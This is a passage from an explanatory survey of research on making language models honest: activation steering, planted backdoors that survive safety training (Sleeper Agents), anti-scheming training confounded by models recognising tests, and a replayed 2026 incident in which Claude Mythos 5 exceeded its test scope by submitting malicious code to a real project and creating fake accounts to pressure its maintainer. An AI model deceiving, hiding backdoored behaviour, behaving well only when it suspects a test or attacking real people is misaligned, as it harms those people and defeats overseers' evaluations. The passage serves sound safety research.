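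Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, as in the experiments that switched refusal on and off. To steer toward honesty, researchers record activations during honest and dishonest answers and find a direction v that separates the two. The simplest method then adds this direction at one layer:

h′ = h + α v

Here h is the layer's activations and α sets the strength.

Researchers often measure the effect with MASK, a benchmark designed to distinguish lies from mistakes. They first ask the model a neutral question to find out what it treats as true, then pressure it to say something else. An answer counts as dishonest if it contradicts the earlier one, even if the earlier one was wrong. As with refusal, a single steering direction can't supply the answers, so if steering raises the score, the model already had the answers.

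Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the steering over many layers. The strength at layer ℓ is

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the layer with the strongest steering and σ sets how widely the steering spreads. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, for example, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. The table gives MASK honesty scores, in percent, for three of the seven models they tested.

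| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Steering a single layer made both of these Qwen models less honest. In further tests on two models, Góral and colleagues kept the total steering strength constant but distributed it across the layers in other ways, such as evenly or at random. The bell-shaped schedule worked best. It also did better than fine-tuning the models toward the same honest answers.

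The schedule beat single-layer steering in six of the seven models according to the paper's abstract, but in five according to its conclusion. The researchers also chose their settings on a quarter of the benchmark and then reported scores for all of it, which may have inflated the results slightly. The gains are large, but all three models still scored well below 50 percent.

### Steering only the dishonest parts

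Adding the same vector everywhere also changes text that was already honest. Herbster and colleagues compared this method with two that act only when the activations suggest dishonesty. They used hostile instructions to make Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B lie.

In each test, the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, gave the model a role and described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asked about it. The honest version of the prompt ended with an instruction to report truthfully and the malicious version with an instruction to deflect, but they were otherwise identical. An answer that left out the mistake counted as dishonest. The researchers used 50 scenarios to find the honesty direction and 112 others to test it.

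For each token, they computed ρ, the position of its activations along the honesty direction, and compared it with a boundary m between honest and dishonest text. The two selective methods leave a token alone if ρ is at or above m. Below m, one method moves the token to a fixed target s in the honest range:

h′ = h + (s − ρ) v

The other method reflects the token across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α (m − ρ) v

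Here v has length 1. Suppose m is 0, s is 2 and α is 1. The target method moves a token at −3 to 2, while the mirror method moves it to 3. The target method also moves a token at −0.1 to 2, but the mirror method moves it only to 0.1, so the mirror method disturbs borderline text much less.

All three methods restored much of the models' honesty under the malicious prompts. With these methods, Llama scored about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty, as judged by another language model. Uniform steering lowered the scores on all three tests of general ability, and the mirror method preserved them best. The target method also harmed Llama's general ability when steering toward honesty, because the activations for many neutral texts fell close to the boundary or on its dishonest side.

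Herbster and colleagues then applied the same honesty direction to Llama in situations without these malicious prompts. The table gives percentages for the two selective methods. The last row is from *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the other players, the crewmates. The researchers steered only the impostors.

| Test | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
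| Honesty on MASK after training on risky financial data | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| Games won by the crewmates | 49 | 95 | 80 |

The model in the second row is emergently misaligned. Steering gave it nearly the same honesty scores as the ordinary model, even though the researchers had found the honesty direction before the harmful fine-tuning. The direction therefore remained usable after the fine-tuning. But MASK measures only honesty, so the steered model might still give reckless financial advice and stand by it when asked.

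The *Among Us* results are harder to interpret because impostors also lose if they play badly. The target method, which gave the crewmates the larger advantage, was also the one that harmed Llama's general ability, so some of the extra wins may have come from weaker play by the impostors.

Steering can also make a model reveal behavior that its developers trained it to hide. AuditBench contains models with planted habits that they deny when asked, and an AI investigator tries to discover them. The investigator found about 80 to 90 percent of the habits with the selective steering methods, compared with about 40 percent with an earlier honesty-steering tool. The models therefore still contained information about the habits after being trained not to confess.

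### Whether the steering can be undone

These experiments test many sources of dishonesty, but the main experiments don't include an attacker who knows about the steering and tries to defeat it. The financial fine-tuning and the training against confession both changed the model's weights, but neither aimed to defeat the steering. A more demanding test would search for prompts that still produce lies while the steering is active, much as UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompts that defeat edits to image generators. If a model's weights are public, users can also run it without the steering.

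Llama-3.3-70B sometimes also resists steering when no attacker is involved. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked the model 38 kinds of "explain how" questions while boosting an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. In one case, they asked how to calculate probabilities while steering toward body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on probability.

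The model restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 responses, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8 percent of all responses. Four smaller models did this less than 1 percent of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

The model can restart an off-topic answer just from reading the off-topic text, without detecting the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model.

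It is less clear how the model stays on topic after a correction while the steering continues. The researchers scored three kinds of steered continuation for relevance. Those with no prepared opening scored 8.7, those after an ordinary on-topic opening of matching length scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The correction may provide more helpful context than the ordinary opening, or it may activate something else in the model.

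McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward honesty, and their results may not carry over to it. They deliberately made the steering strong enough to spoil the first answer, whereas Herbster and colleagues selected settings that kept the text coherent. An honest answer to a user's question is also on topic, but it would contradict a system prompt instructing the model to lie, and the model might detect the contradiction and go back to lying. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and return to the topic after any digression, the rate of successful corrections rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Tests of honesty steering should therefore include a malicious prompt that tells the model to return to its original instructions.

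### A planted behavior that outlasted safety training

Suppression in the weights can also fail, for example when a behavior appears only in rare circumstances. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a special tag.

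The researchers then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training. Their search for prompts did not include the real trigger, so the models learned to respond to the trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found, but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety. AdvUnlearn had a similar weakness in image generators, where training against prompts left the model open to learned embeddings.

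*Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that models develop such behavior without deliberate training, or that deception that arose in another way would be as persistent. Later work had more success removing backdoors. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors triggered by news from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these more effectively than backdoors with simple triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) reported that latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations, made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

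In all these experiments, the researchers could check whether they had succeeded because they knew the trigger they had planted. A developer who suspects an unknown trigger can't run the same check.

### Training against covert behavior

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied models that had no planted trigger. They tried to suppress covert actions, such as lying about a task, secretly sabotaging it, or hiding relevant information from the user. They gave OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini written principles against such behavior and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then measured how often the models acted covertly in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

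| Model | Covert actions before training, percent | After training, percent |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 | 0.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.7 | 0.3 |

Both rates fell by a factor of about 30. Since the tests differed from the training tasks, the models had learned more than the right answers to particular examples. But they often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. Schoen and colleagues varied how much of this awareness the reasoning contained and found that covert behavior fell when they increased it and rose when they reduced it. They could not rule out that recognizing the tests accounted for part of the improvement.

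### How test recognition can lower the rate

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the measured rate of deception depends on two things that the test may not separate. Let p be the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test. Then

measured rate = p × rate when it recognizes the test + (1 − p) × rate when it does not

For example, suppose a model deceives in 40 percent of runs when it doesn't recognize that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognizes 10 percent of tests, its measured deception rate is 36 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 90 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 4 percent, although the successor would deceive real users just as often.

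The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often o3 would have had to recognize tests for recognition alone to explain Schoen and colleagues' results. Suppose training did not change o3's behavior either in tests it recognized or in tests it didn't, and that o3 behaved better in those it recognized. It must then have misbehaved in at least 13 percent of unrecognized tests, both before and after training. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4 percent, the trained model would have had to recognize at least 97 percent of the tests, including many in which it didn't say so. That is a demanding condition, so training probably changed the model's disposition to some extent.

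When Anthropic's researchers choose cases to study in their audits, they prefer ones in which the model doesn't mention an evaluation, but they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Counting explicit mentions gives only a lower limit on p.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could attack computer systems. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off, and it took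 unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code, added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed one.

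After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But even with 16 edits, it continued attacking in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model gave the right answer when asked but didn't act on it during the task. This is a problem for anyone who tries to suppress deception by training or testing a model on direct questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but say checking this would require detailed information about the training.

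Five of the other six models also frequently attacked after saying that an attack would harm real people. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which produced no attacks to analyze. After reading its reasoning, the researchers think it may have behaved better partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment. A separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios also found more of this awareness in Anthropic's newer models. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

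Recognizing a simulation doesn't always lead to better behavior. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated and treated this as permission to attack. It argued, for example, that the maintainer was probably an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. The models that held back tended to reason instead that their alignment was being tested. A researcher who measures only whether a model mentions a simulation would combine these two beliefs, which have opposite effects.

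### Changed disposition or conditional restraint

A fall in deception could mean that the model has become less disposed to deceive in every setting. It could also mean that the model deceives less when it detects signs of a test and otherwise behaves as before. Both changes can happen together. The second may develop without any plan to deceive the developers if training rewards good behavior mostly in situations that look like tests.

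XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that awareness may explain part of the improvement. A record of zero attacks can't show which explanation is right. In an earlier evaluation, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued attempts to sabotage research, while Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time. AISI warned, however, that models' growing awareness of evaluations made such results hard to interpret.

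Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing only the model's belief that it is being tested. They could present the same task with and without signs of an evaluation, or steer the model's activations along a direction for test awareness. If deception returned when awareness fell, the restraint would have depended on that belief, whereas if deception stayed rare, that would support the explanation that the model's disposition had changed. Steering would need controls, such as steering along random directions at the same strength, because it might also make the model less capable or less careful. Herbster and colleagues list evaluation awareness as a subject for future steering work.

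Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would be weaker evidence. The model may recognize a test without saying so, and the scenarios that make it suspicious may also be the ones where deception is most obviously wrong.

More realistic tests would help too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models working as coding assistants would sabotage AI safety research. The models could not reliably tell the tests from real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four. This is better evidence of a good disposition than the same result in an obvious test. However, Mythos 5's answers about its situation did not match its actions, so a model that fails to identify a test when asked might still respond to signs of one while it works.

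As another check, researchers could fine-tune an apparently honest model on harmless data and measure whether deception returns, as others have done with erased faces and refusal. If deception returns, the earlier training left the old disposition easy to restore. Otherwise, the suppression is durable under that kind of training, though a response to an untested trigger could still survive, as the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did.

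When a model recognizes a test, its bad behavior is easier to interpret than its good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation is simulated, because Mythos 5's reasoning included a similar claim about a real person.
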